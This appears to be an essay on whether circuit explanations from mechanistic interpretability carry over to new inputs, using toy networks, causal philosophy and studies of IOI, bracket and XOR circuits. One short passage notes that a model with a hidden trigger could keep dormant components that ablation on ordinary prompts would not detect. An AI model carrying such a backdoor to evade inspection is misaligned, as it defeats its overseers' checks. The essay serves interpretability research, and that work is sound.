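Putting new names in a prompt changes nothing about the network that processes it. This suggests a simple argument that circuit explanations must carry over to new inputs:

1. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed.
2. The weights and the architecture together determine the network's output on every possible input.
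3. A circuit is part of the network those weights define.
4. So a circuit found on some inputs must do the same job on all of them.

The first three steps are true. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) states the second almost word for word. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah) compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program that one could reverse engineer. The argument is also stronger here than in economics or biology. The Phillips curve broke down because people's expectations changed, and an anaesthetic can block a sodium channel, but nothing comparable happens inside a frozen network.

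Step 4 still doesn't follow. A circuit explanation describes some of the network's parts, and it also assumes that the rest can be left out. We can write the network's output as

f(x) = C(x) + R(x),

where C is what the circuit contributes and R is what everything else contributes. (In real networks the two also interact, which only adds ways for the explanation to fail.) Ablation experiments show that on the tested inputs, replacing R(x) with a constant makes little difference. The fixed weights guarantee that R is the same *function* on a new input, but not that it has the same *value* there.

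*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) raises a similar problem for circuits extracted from a single prompt. A circuit with ten connections might match the full model exactly on that prompt while computing a very different function. Adding connections could bring the circuit closer to the model overall but worsen its match on that prompt.

### A network with two units

Consider a network that takes a number x and computes

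h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 10)
y = h₁ + 5h₂.

Suppose every input observed so far lies between 0 and 10. On all of these, h₂ is 0, so y = h₁. A researcher ablates h₂ by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another observed input. All three values are 0, so the output never changes, and the circuit with only h₁ is perfectly faithful on these inputs.

The researcher also patches h₁, overwriting it with 12 while x is 4. The output is y = 12, as the circuit predicts. Then someone enters the input 12.

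| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Circuit's prediction (y = h₁) | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| x = 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| x = 4, h₁ patched to 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| x = 12 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| x = 12, h₁ patched to 13 | 13 | 2 | 13 | 23 |

The output is 22, nearly twice the prediction, although the weights are the same and the researcher made no mistake. More patches of the same kind would not have helped, because overwriting h₁ with any value v gives y = v for every x from 0 to 10.

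Someone who had never looked inside the network could have fitted the rule y = x to the same observations. That rule also predicts 12, so on this input the circuit explanation is no better than a behavioural fit.

### Why the patch gave no warning

The patch and the new input both raised h₁ from 4 to 12. The patch changed nothing else, so it met Woodward's conditions M1 to M4 for an intervention on h₁. The new input also raised h₂ from 0 to 2, which added 10 to the output y. Changing x from 4 to 12 is therefore not an intervention on h₁ with respect to y. It breaks M3 because it also affects y through h₂. Changing the air pressure breaks M3 in the same way in Woodward's barometer example.

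The barometer still predicts storms when the air pressure changes, but not when someone nails the dial in place. The equation y = h₁, by contrast, still holds when someone overwrites h₁ but fails when x rises above 10. A relation can therefore be invariant under every internal intervention on its variable and still fail on a new input.

Part of the explanation still holds. When x is 12, raising h₁ from 12 to 13 raises y from 22 to 23, so a unit change in h₁ still changes y by one. Hitchcock and Woodward require little more than this to count their plant-height equation as minimally explanatory.

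So a circuit explanation can correctly describe what a component contributes and still be wrong about the output. Researchers might know exactly how much a name mover head adds to the score for "Mary" on a new prompt without knowing which name GPT-2 small will choose.

### What a reader of the weights can see

Someone who reads all the weights of the two-unit network does much better. The −10 inside h₂ means that this unit starts to contribute above 10, and the 5 sets how strongly. One can calculate the output of 22 from these numbers without running the network.

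No amount of behavioural data from 0 to 10 could reveal this. Changing the threshold to 20, or the 5 to −5, would leave every observed output the same, but the output for x = 12 would be 12 after the first change and 2 after the second.

Reading the weights also shows exactly where y = h₁ stops holding. In Woodward's view, we do not normally learn a generalisation's limits from the generalisation itself. The full equation is related to y = h₁ roughly as the van der Waals equation is to the ideal gas law. The van der Waals equation adds two constants for each gas, one for the size of its molecules and one for the attraction between them. As Woodward points out, it holds wherever the ideal gas law does, and also in some conditions where that law fails.

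Researchers have made successful predictions of this sort about a trained model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In one task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list sits inside another list. The circuit they found works in three steps:

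1. Mark every opening bracket.
2. Average these marks over all the text so far.
3. Output two closing brackets if the average is high enough, and otherwise one.

The researchers predicted that the averaging in step 2 would cause errors. In a very long nested list, the brackets make up a small share of the text, so the average should fall too low and the model should close only one bracket. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close two brackets on a flat list. Both predictions were correct. The long lists also caused errors in the full model, with nothing ablated, and in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

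Someone who had seen only short lists would probably have fitted the rule "close two brackets if the list is nested", which predicts neither error. This is good evidence for the extrapolation claim, at least on closely related inputs. But the useful knowledge here came from how the circuit computes one of its variables. Something outside the circuit could have corrected the error on long lists, and the researchers had to run the full model to find out that nothing did.

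### Three kinds of failure

A component outside the circuit may do nothing on the tested inputs and become active on a new one, as in the two-unit network. A model with a hidden trigger may contain such components, and ablating them on prompts without the trigger would have no effect. Redundancy can also hide a component that is already active. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a small circuit may account for the whole effect and still omit some of the components that contribute to it.

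*A component's role changes.* Suppose instead that y = s × h₁, where another unit supplies s, and s is 1 on every observed input. Patching h₁ would again suggest that y = h₁. On a new input where s is −1 and h₁ is 4, y is −4, and raising h₁ to 5 lowers y to −5. Now even the direction of h₁'s effect has reversed, though no weight has changed.

The patches on the old inputs fitted equally well with h₁ passing its value to the output and with h₁ setting the output's size while s sets its sign. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that showing that a component matters does not show what it does. In their example from neuroscience, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The first result alone would have made the region seem more essential than it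 is. Researchers have to repeat their patches on different kinds of input to find a change in a network component's role.

*A variable leaves the range in which its description held.* Let y be h₁ or 15, whichever is smaller. The equation y = h₁ is then exact up to 15, but an input of 20 gives y = 15. Newton's laws fail similarly near the speed of light, as does the bracket circuit when a long list pushes its average below the usual values for nested lists. Patching on old inputs can reveal this failure in advance, because the variable that leaves its range is part of the circuit. With x at 4, for example, overwriting h₁ with 20 gives y = 15. However, a patch this extreme may put a real network into a state that no input would produce.

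### Inspecting the rest of a large model

Researchers have to look outside the circuit to rule out dormant components. In the two-unit network, there is one other unit to check. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit leaves out 118 attention heads, and its description does not cover the MLPs.

For larger models, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLPs with a substitute made of up to tens of millions of more readable units, called features. It then graphs how the active features produced the answer to one prompt. By default the graph omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress others that mean roughly "can't answer". The researchers identified the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin", a method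 that works well when someone already suspects which comparison matters. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as only "locally valid", and their ideal is a description whose units and connections hold everywhere.

One way to pursue that ideal is to read the connections from the weights, without choosing a prompt. The direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a virtual weight, a number that depends only on the model's weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares connections found this way with the circuit for the prompt "The team completed all". Two strong connections found in the weights also appeared in that circuit, which is some evidence that the strongest connections hold across contexts.

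But a strong connection may do nothing useful. Models pack many features into far fewer dimensions, which creates accidental connections between unrelated features, called interference weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. In that model, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

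This tiny model has about 331 million virtual weights. Turner and colleagues found that removing the 70 per cent with the least effect on its outputs raised its prediction error by only 0.01 nats, from a training error of about 3.3. They estimate that tens of millions are helpful, which is still far too many to read by hand.

This filter also has a problem with extrapolation, because it judges each connection by its effect on training text. If we filtered the two-unit network using inputs from 0 to 10, we would delete h₂. Training text is much more varied than the 15 IOI templates, so the filter could well keep whatever matters for a prompt like the one with "Mary was happy", which falls outside the templates but resembles training text. The filter is more likely to discard connections that matter only on inputs unlike anything in training.

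In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) acknowledge that interference weights are real connections. They mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. They think alignment researchers can probably ignore the weights for the most part, but are not fully convinced. They also suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to analysing a whole model at once, and say they studied one prompt at a time mainly to avoid it.

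Another approach is to train models with fewer connections to check. In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, the four main components of a circuit for closing quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Someone could plausibly examine the other 32. But the main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts omitted from its simple description have 1,217 more. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think it is infeasible to fully interpret the most capable models this way.

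Automation could help test explanations for many weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and had a language model write a short rule for where in the text this made a difference. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent. On fresh text, the rules passed reliably for 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights sampled from two sparse models, but for only 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones. The fresh text was of the same kind as the text used to write the rules, and resembled the models' training data, so a weight that mattered only on some other kind of text would have appeared to have no effect.

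## Do circuits found on one set of inputs describe the model on others?

Until someone can read all the relevant weights of a large model, the practical way to look for such failures is to run an explanation and the full model on the same inputs and compare the results. Three 2024 studies of small models were among the first to do this in detail. Researchers have since run similar tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters.

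### The worst prompts in a familiar set

A circuit's faithfulness is usually an average, so it can be high even if the circuit fails badly on a few prompts. To find such prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published circuits:

- The *IOI* circuit in GPT-2 small.
- The *greater-than* circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94.
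- The *docstring* circuit, in a four-layer model without MLPs, which names the next parameter in the written description of a Python function.

They measured the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The margin between two names ignores every other word, but KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

D = Σ M(t) ln [M(t) / C(t)],

where M(t) is the full model's probability for token t and C(t) is the circuit's. D is 0 if the two agree completely. It grows when the circuit gives little probability to a token that the model makes likely. If the model were certain of "Mary" and the circuit gave "Mary" a probability of c, D would be −ln c. A divergence of 0.69 would then mean that the circuit gives "Mary" 50 per cent, and a divergence of 5.15 would mean about 0.6 per cent.

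To run a circuit alone, they replaced the values of everything outside it with those from a run on another sentence. For each task, they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement sentences at random and tested all one million pairs. They also tested a million matched pairs, in which the replacement shares more with the prompt, as it did when researchers originally found the circuits. For example, both sentences in a matched IOI pair mention the same place and object.

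| Circuit | Mean, any pair | Maximum, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |

Much of the very large mean divergence between the circuit and the full model on unrestricted pairs comes from the replacement sentences. In the worst IOI pair, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the replacement was "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The full model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them", which sensibly completes the replacement sentence.

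Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the unrestricted pairs because nothing in the IOI explanation depends on the place or the object, so changing these outside the circuit should do no harm. The unrestricted pairs are therefore a fair test of the claim that nothing else matters. But they are a poor measure of how well the circuit tracks the model when the rest of the network is processing a similar sentence, which the matched pairs measure better.

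Even with matched pairs, the IOI circuit sometimes fails badly, with its worst divergence more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. For example, when Jacob gives a necklace in a sentence about Stephen and Jacob, the model's top answer is "Stephen" and the circuit's is "Jacob". The greater-than circuit does much better. Its top answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst unrestricted pairs. The divergence in those pairs was large because the prompt contained a late year such as 1694, which leaves few possible answers, while the replacement contained an early year such as 1601, which leaves many.

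Many of the IOI circuit's worst failures involve romantic objects. The prompts use eight objects, and "kiss" and "necklace" account for six of the ten worst unrestricted pairs. All four "kiss" pairs contain the same prompt, which weakens this evidence, but the two objects also account for seven of the ten worst matched pairs, where the prompts are all different. When the researchers sorted the unrestricted pairs by object, the circuit did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace", though it also did badly on some other objects. They hypothesize that components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when a romantic object appears, but they did not identify these components.

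Kisses and necklaces came from the same lists as the other objects, so these failures occurred on prompts that the circuit was supposed to cover, but they did not show in the average.

How many prompts must one test to trust the rest? Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso answer this for percentiles. Let x be the true 95th percentile of the divergence, so that 95 per cent of pairs fall below it. Draw n independent pairs, sort them, and use as the estimate a value slightly above the 95 per cent mark, such as the one at 96 per cent. This estimate is too low only if at least 96 per cent of the draws fell below x. Since each draw has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the binomial distribution gives the exact probability. In general, for a percentile p and a safety margin ε,

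P(estimate ≥ x) = P(Y ≤ k − 1) ≥ 1 − exp(−2nε²),

where k is (p + ε)n, rounded up, and Y is the number of draws that fall below x. With p at 0.95 and ε at 0.01, the exact formula requires 1,282 draws for 95 per cent confidence. The simpler expression on the right would require 14,979. To bound the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236 draws.

The million unrestricted pairs are not independent, because they combine the same 1,000 prompts with the same 1,000 replacements. Counting them cautiously as 1,000 draws gives about 92 per cent confidence in a bound on the 95th percentile. The bound never covers the maximum, and it applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample. Another thousand prompts from the IOI templates would improve the estimate for those templates but provide no evidence about a prompt containing "Mary was happy".

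### When both names repeat

Nainani and colleagues tested such prompts. Their double prompts add that sentence, so the three-step IOI algorithm gives no answer. Their triple prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", which makes the right answer the most frequent name. The algorithm still gives no answer, and a version that removed only the most frequent name would give the wrong one.

They ran the full model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. They then searched for a new circuit on the double prompts and another on the triple prompts using path patching, the method Wang and colleagues had used to find the original.

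| Prompts | Full model's margin | Original circuit's margin | Original circuit's faithfulness | New circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | – |
| Double | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 0.765 |
| Triple | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.778 |

The model still usually prefers the right name. On double prompts, it gives "Mary" a probability of about 89 per cent when only the two names are compared. The circuit does even better than the model on these prompts, and much better on triple prompts. This is a problem because a faithful circuit would match the model's performance, giving a score of 1.

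A ratio like 2.586 can exaggerate the mismatch between circuit and model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that the most extreme scores for single prompts usually arise because the model's own effect is close to zero, and dividing by a tiny number makes a small mismatch look very large. A shrinking denominator explains part of the rise in the table, since the circuit's margin is almost the same on triple prompts as on base prompts while the model's is much smaller. But the difference between the two margins also grew, from less than 0.4 to more than 1.9, so the mismatch is real.

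The circuit succeeded because of how the researchers isolated it. It consists of particular routes for information as well as particular heads, and the routes into its duplicate token heads start only at the second "John". No other word needed such a route on base prompts. To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the information on all other routes with averages. On a double prompt, this erases the information that "Mary" also occurs twice. The heads that detect repetition can then respond only to "John", so the S-inhibition heads direct attention away from "John" and the name mover heads copy "Mary".

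The ablation led the circuit to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after S2, their label for the second mention of the subject. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much.

The new circuits kept all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original. The circuit for double prompts added 10 connections, which carry information from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition, and the circuit for triple prompts added 20. The original connections therefore make up 92 per cent of the connections in the double-prompt circuit and 85 per cent in the triple-prompt circuit.

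The components carried over well. The same heads had the largest effects on all three kinds of prompt and seemed to do the same jobs, although the name mover heads' attention in the full model changed noticeably. Neither the stated algorithm nor the isolated circuit's match to the model carried over.

The algorithm also fails to explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the new circuit do better on double prompts when "Mary" comes before "John", but none of the algorithm's three steps involves the order of the names. Nainani and colleagues traced the effect of order to a previous token head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first.

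This result gives mixed support to the extrapolation claim. The behavioural rule about the subject of the last clause still gives the right answer on these prompts, but it doesn't explain why the model's margin falls. The roles of the heads can explain the fall. If some heads detect repeated names and others suppress them, repeating "Mary" should make the model less sure of "Mary", and it does. Wang and colleagues had already seen the full model do worse on similar prompts. On these prompts, the description of the heads was more useful than either the algorithm or the isolated circuit.

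### Brackets inside brackets

Researchers often simplify a component before describing what it does. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such simplifications hold on new inputs. They trained small two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets. The strings used 20 kinds of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The task was to predict the kind of each closing bracket that came at least ten positions after its opening bracket.

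They tested the models on three sorts of string:

- *Seen structures* have the same pattern of opening and closing as a training string, but with other kinds of bracket. If ([]) was in the training data, {()} would count.
- *Unseen structures* have a new pattern but are no deeper than the training strings.
- *Unseen depths* come from a version of the language that allows nesting up to 20 deep.

The trained models were perfectly accurate on held-out strings like those in training, almost perfectly accurate on unseen structures, and about 75 per cent accurate on unseen depths. They seemed to use a sensible algorithm in which the first layer computes each bracket's depth and the second attends to the most recent unmatched bracket at the current depth.

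The second layer finds that bracket by comparing a vector for the current position, called a query, with vectors for the earlier positions, called keys. To simplify this step, the researchers took the queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and found the directions that account for most of their variation. They then ran the model with only the top few directions kept in the queries and keys. With four dimensions kept, in a model with a hidden dimension of 32, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on seen structures. On unseen structures, the two often disagreed, although the original remained almost perfect.

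The remaining directions apparently captured only coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. This was enough for familiar strings but not for many new ones. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model often failed where the original succeeded at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training data.

Another simplification had the opposite fault of overstating the original model's accuracy. The second layer gives nearly all its attention to one bracket, so the researchers gave that bracket all of it, a change that does not depend on any sample of data. The simplified model closely matched the original on seen and unseen structures, but was slightly more accurate on unseen depths. At those depths, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but still errs because it also gives some to others.

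Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, suggest why the most prominent directions can miss what matters on new inputs. They trained small networks to report two facts about a list of zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard fact was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, but the easy fact accounted for far more of the variation in their internal values. A plot of the two most prominent directions showed almost no trace of the hard fact. Training on the hard fact first reduced the difference but didn't remove it. A method that keeps only the directions that vary most can therefore discard something the network needs.

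Friedman and colleagues also found the gap in somewhat larger models trained to predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions, simplified one head at a time, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models matched the originals less well on the new languages, but no less well on deeply nested Java. The gap was widest for closing brackets, repeated variable names and other predictions that depend on one exact earlier item. For repeated names, simplifying a single head reduced agreement with the original to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on an unseen language.

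### One task, several circuits

These early tests used small models and few tasks. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested GPT-2 small and two models with seven and eight billion parameters on 32 variants of four tasks. The variants differ in complexity, grammar or subject matter, but not in what counts as a right answer. For example, one IOI variant has three people instead of two, and another replaces the names with single letters. They found a separate circuit for each variant and tried it on related variants. A circuit *transferred* if it was about as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

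Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. All nine pairs for continuing a repeated sequence transferred both ways, but only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs did. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that two distinct mechanisms share some parts. The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence of different mechanisms.

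A circuit can score well on a mixed set of prompts even when the model uses different circuits for different kinds of prompt in the set. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box, and found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found on either task alone did very badly on the other. The mixed circuit was largely a combination of these two, and only 2 per cent of its connections were in neither.

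Scores also fell sharply between some variants of the box task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Earlier work offers a possible reason. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models answer questions like "What does Tim love?" after reading a list of people and the food or drink each one loves. Other researchers had concluded that models do this by position. For example, the model works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and then retrieves the fourth food or drink.

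To test this, they designed pairs of prompts for which different mechanisms predict different answers. Suppose the original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. The other text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the model's internal state at the last word of the second prompt into the run on the first. The answer then depends on what that state contains:

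- If it contains a position, the second, the answer is "jam".
- If it contains the name in the question, Ann, the answer is "ale".
- If it points directly to the answer, pie, the answer is "pie".

The positional account worked well in tests with two or three pairs. With 20 pairs, it still worked for items at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle. There the positional signal became blurred, so the model often chose a nearby item, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. An explanation that combined all three mechanisms reached 95 per cent agreement with a model's next-token probabilities. It also predicted the models well on much longer inputs, in which ordinary text separated the pairs.

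### How much change is too much?

Circuits vary in how much rewording they can tolerate without changing. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models that rate sentences for qualities such as grammaticality. Rewording the instruction while keeping the rest of the format changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of sentences did. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits found with the original and reworded instructions shared 74.9 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 65 to 70 per cent for circuits found on two halves of the same data.

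*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports much larger changes between templates. When GPT-2 small has to make a verb agree with its subject, the circuits for individual prompts fall into two groups by template. Circuits overlap heavily within a group but share almost nothing across groups. Circuits also differed between templates in the sparse models of Gao and colleagues. Because the number of templates is unlimited, the researchers doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task. But low overlap does not prove that the model computes the task differently, because circuits with different connections may perform the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found for a copying task.

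*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each IOI prompt separately, rather than averaging over prompts, and examines the signals that pass between components. In GPT-2 small, the circuits form clusters that depend mainly on the order of the names, and heads in different clusters receive different signals for identifying the right name. In Pythia-160M, small changes in wording matter more. Across translations of the task, models reuse many components but often send language-specific signals between them, a difference that a list of shared heads would not show.

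de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, turned the lack of transfer into a prediction. They gave 13 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent for digits, 36.4 for English words, 17.9 for Spanish and 6.8 for Italian. For each model they identified the 1 per cent of MLP units that contributed most to sums in digits, then measured how much these units contributed when the sum was in words. If they contributed little, the model almost always got the answer wrong. If they contributed a lot, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. This circuit therefore says more about when a model will fail on a new format than about when it will succeed. De Varda and colleagues do not know what algorithm the units carry out, so they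 can't yet explain why the relationship holds or when it would break down.

There is less evidence about attribution graphs, the single-prompt diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs for 100 prompts to trace how a model represents concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. The graphs differed at the periphery but shared a core of features that appeared 6 to 21 times as often as randomly chosen ones. Random features are a weak comparison, because the researchers had selected the core features for predicting the concept well, and most random features are unrelated to it. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) similarly separates core features from variable ones by how much their activations change across altered prompts. A feature that is stable under every tested alteration could still change under an untested one.

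### Narrow ranges and mistaken explanations

On Woodward's account, an explanation can be correct over a small domain, so a circuit explanation that fails on new inputs may still correctly describe the model's computation on the inputs where researchers tested it.

The positional account of lists seems to be a case of this kind. It works for short lists and at both ends of long ones, but adding more pairs weakens the signal it relies on. Giving all the attention to one bracket is also a good approximation until the nesting gets too deep. It was reasonable to leave the route from a second "Mary" out of the IOI circuit, because the base prompts contain no second "Mary".

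The three-step IOI algorithm, by contrast, was wrong from the start as a full description of what GPT-2 small does. The algorithm removes a repeated name, but the heads only make that name less likely, by an amount that depends on other things. Removing the name and making it less likely lead to the same answer on base prompts, so those prompts did not reveal the mistake. The clusters that Franco and colleagues found are further evidence that the algorithm is incomplete, since the order of the names affects the mechanism even when only one name repeats. The weaker claim that repeating a name makes the model less likely to choose it still holds.

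The failures on prompts about kisses and necklaces also count against the original explanation, because those prompts were among the ones it was meant to cover. If components outside the circuit respond to romantic objects, the circuit was incomplete from the start. By contrast, a circuit that fails on the variants Rai and colleagues tested, such as three-person sentences, may still be right about two-person ones. The mistake would then be calling it the circuit for the whole task.

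The four-dimensional model of the brackets could mean that four dimensions are enough to choose the right bracket in familiar structures, which is true but narrow. It could also mean that the head compares only those four dimensions, which is false even on familiar structures because the full head always uses the others too. Tests on familiar structures barely distinguished these two claims.

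## Do the tests single out one mechanism?

Two explanations can pass all the same tests and still disagree about the next input. Suppose a network computes

y = ax₁ + bx₂,

and x₁ and x₂ are equal on every input anyone has observed. The observations then fix only the sum a + b. If the sum is 3, one researcher may propose that a is 1 and another that a is 2, and more observations of the same kind will never settle the matter. As long as x₁ and x₂ stay equal, this is harmless, because both proposals predict the same output. But if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, one researcher predicts 1 and the other predicts 2.

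Statisticians would say that a and b are not identifiable from these data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

This is close to the distinction philosophers draw between how a mechanism possibly works, as in Watson's diagram of protein synthesis, and how it actually works. Circuit researchers are better placed than Watson was, since the heads and connections in a circuit certainly exist. But the network may not rely on them while all its other parts are running.

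### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data with the rest of the network removed.

They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept every set of readings that matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had about 536 such sets on average, for a total of more than 45,000. One neuron can have several readings because they depend on which values count as "on". For example, if a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its value is 0, 1 or 2. It is an AND gate if only 2 counts as "on", and an OR gate if both 1 and 2 do.

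Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. Many algorithms compute XOR, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "the left input alone is 1, or the right input alone is". Méloux and colleagues chose two algorithms and used interchange interventions to test possible locations for their steps. They found 159 mappings from steps to neurons with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

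The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. But the last few layers of a much larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

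These counts show that the tests cannot establish how a network computes XOR. They show less about extrapolation. A language model can always be given new inputs, but XOR has only four, apart from the small random noise that the researchers added. All 85 circuits agree on those four, which leaves hardly any new input on which they could disagree.

### Nearly separate circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival explanations of how GPT-2 does the indirect object task. They searched for what they call sheaves, circuits that can do the task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

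The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4 per cent of the model's total. Both ranked the right name higher on every prompt, but they shared only 96 connections. Across 20 searches, the circuits used 7,382 different connections in total, and only 11 appeared in all 20.

Those 11 connections alone were over 90 per cent accurate, and three of them reached 86.7 per cent. The three run from the input to the first MLP, from there to one late attention head, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. With only these three connections, no information about the words can affect where the head attends, so it probably lowers the score of "John" more than that of "Mary" simply because "John" occurs twice.

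If that is right, the three connections reach the right answer without the name mover heads that copy "Mary" in the original IOI circuit. Nothing in them would favor "Mary" once adding "Mary was happy" makes both names occur twice. The full model still usually favors "Mary" on such prompts, so this rival would fail on them despite doing well on the original prompts.

Chen and colleagues also prove that rival circuits must exist under certain conditions. The proof relies on superposition, here meaning that all the components add their contributions in the same space. Different combinations can then reach almost the same total, much as 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 both make 7. The argument has four steps:

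1. Assume that each component shifts the model's logits by an amount that does not depend on which other components remain. The effect of a circuit is then the sum of its components' contributions.
2. List this effect as D numbers, one for each logit on each prompt. If no contribution exceeds B, then for a circuit of s components every number lies between −sB and sB.
3. Divide that range into steps of size δ. The possible lists then fall into at most K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D cells, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
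4. If there are more than K circuits of size s, at least two must fall into the same cell, so their summed effects differ by no more than δ on any logit. If there are enough circuits per cell, two of them will also have few components in common.

The totals do not have to match exactly, because the model's top answer usually leads by some margin. Suppose it leads by 3, and using a circuit instead of the full model changes each logit by at most 1. The lead is still at least 1, so the top answer stays the same. In general, the top answer stays the same if its lead is more than twice the largest change in any logit.

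This result depends on Chen and colleagues' unproven assumption that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's. The counting argument also weakens quickly as prompts are added. By the proof's way of counting, GPT-2 small has 156 removable components, which can form at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Each prompt adds at least two numbers to the list, one for each name, which multiplies K by at least four. Counting alone therefore cannot guarantee a rival that works on more than 77 prompts.

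For extrapolation, the more important limit is that the proof covers only the listed prompts. A new prompt adds new numbers, so two circuits whose totals match on every listed prompt may have very different totals on the new one.

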